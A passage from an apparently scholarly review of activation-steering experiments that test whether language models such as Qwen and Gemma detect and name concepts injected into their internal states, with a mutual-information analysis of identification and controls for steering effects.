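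In the third experiment, the injection stopped before the answer began. This hardly affected detection, but it made Qwen mention the concept less often at layers 50 to 90. Lederman and Mahowald infer that Qwen's guess wasn't yet fixed when it detected the injection, and that continued steering produced the concept word later. But at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where their case for real detection is strongest, stopping early made no significant difference to how often the concept appeared. At those layers, whatever allows Qwen to mention the concept is already in place when the answer begins.

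The fourth experiment measured how far into its reply Qwen named a concept. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words at layer 35. The first token of the reply often made the detection clear. If the model identified the concept as it detected the injection, correct names should come as early as wrong ones. But the vector stayed active while Qwen wrote, so it could push the concept into the text at each further word. Repeating the timing analysis with injections that stop before the answer would show whether correct names still appear and, if so, whether they still come late.

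### Measuring identification in bits

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report contrary evidence. After injecting one of their nine concepts into the earlier turn, they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose it from a numbered list. They shuffled the list five times and read the probabilities at each layer. The result is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each injected concept and a column for each answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and the other cells show which concepts the model mistakes for which.

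Mutual information summarizes the whole table as the number of bits that the answer gives about the injected concept. With nine equally likely concepts, it is

I = log₂(9) − H(concept | answer)

The first term, 3.17 bits, is the uncertainty before anyone sees the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the answers are unrelated to the injections, I is 0, and if each answer identifies one concept, I is 3.17. Unlike accuracy, mutual information counts consistent errors as informative. If a model always answered "love" for "fear" and "fear" for "love", its accuracy would fall but the mutual information would stay the same.

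With an accurate description of the injection, the model's answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory one. Gaining 1.05 bits is equivalent to narrowing nine concepts to about 4.3 equally likely ones. The paper prints the matrix from a different prompt, the best of 24, where the answers carried 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never cats or bread. All the matrices come from late layers, and the information declines in the last few layers before the output.

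These figures conflict less than they seem to with Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses of "apple". If a model names the right concept on a third of trials and answers "apple" on the rest, and apple isn't on the list, its answers carry a third of 3.17 bits, or about 1.05. That is as much information as the answers of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model carry, even though all the wrong guesses are uninformative. Wrong guesses alone therefore can't show how much information a model's answers carry about the injected concept.

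Experimenters who work from sampled answers should also know that mutual information is biased upward. With nine concepts, nine possible answers and N trials, a model that guesses at random will appear to transmit roughly

64 / (2N·ln 2)

bits. This is about 0.05 bits for 900 trials but 0.5 for 90. Shuffling the targets and recalculating gives a more exact estimate to subtract.

### Does naming go beyond steering?

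Lederman and Mahowald object that a concept can become more likely in the answer simply because the injection steered the model toward it. The trace that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shows that the effect of steering persists, but not that the model recognized the concept as injected.

*Did I See It or Think It?* includes a control for this objection. The researchers applied the same injection but asked the model for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma-3-27B named the concept on 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about an injection. Steering alone can't explain that difference. But of the five models for which the comparison was possible, only Gemma showed it. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of them, compared with 8.7% when asked for the first word that came to mind.

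The forum study of 14 open models tested content differently, by asking each model whether it detected a thought about a particular concept and injecting either that concept or a very different one. If a model has access to the content, the matching concept should move its answer toward yes much more than the other concept does. No model showed a significant difference. Averaging could have hidden an effect limited to a few layers or strengths, but this is still the most direct evidence that a yes answer doesn't depend on the content.

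Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts that improved detection also improved identification in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with a correlation of 0.68 across 24 prompts. This suggests that detection and identification rely on something in common. In two larger models, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant.

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "content-agnostic". It can mean that any disturbance sets off the detector, but the weak response to random directions contradicts this. It can also mean that the detector's output doesn't specify the concept, which random directions can't test. A smoke alarm is content-agnostic only in the second sense, because it responds to smoke but not to loud music, and gives the same signal whether toast or a curtain is burning. Most of the evidence from Qwen3-235B fits a detector of this kind, combined with a separate and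 less reliable way of naming the concept. Gemma-3-27B seems to have better access to the content, at least with a blank image and a favorable prompt.

Running the nine-concept task twice with the same injections could separate recognition from steering. One version would ask the model which concept was injected, and the other would ask it to pick any item from the same list. If the first version yields 1.05 bits and the second 0.9, the model's choice mostly reflects steering. If the second yields 0.1, the model uses information about the injected concept mainly when asked about the injection, and the case for recognition is much stronger.
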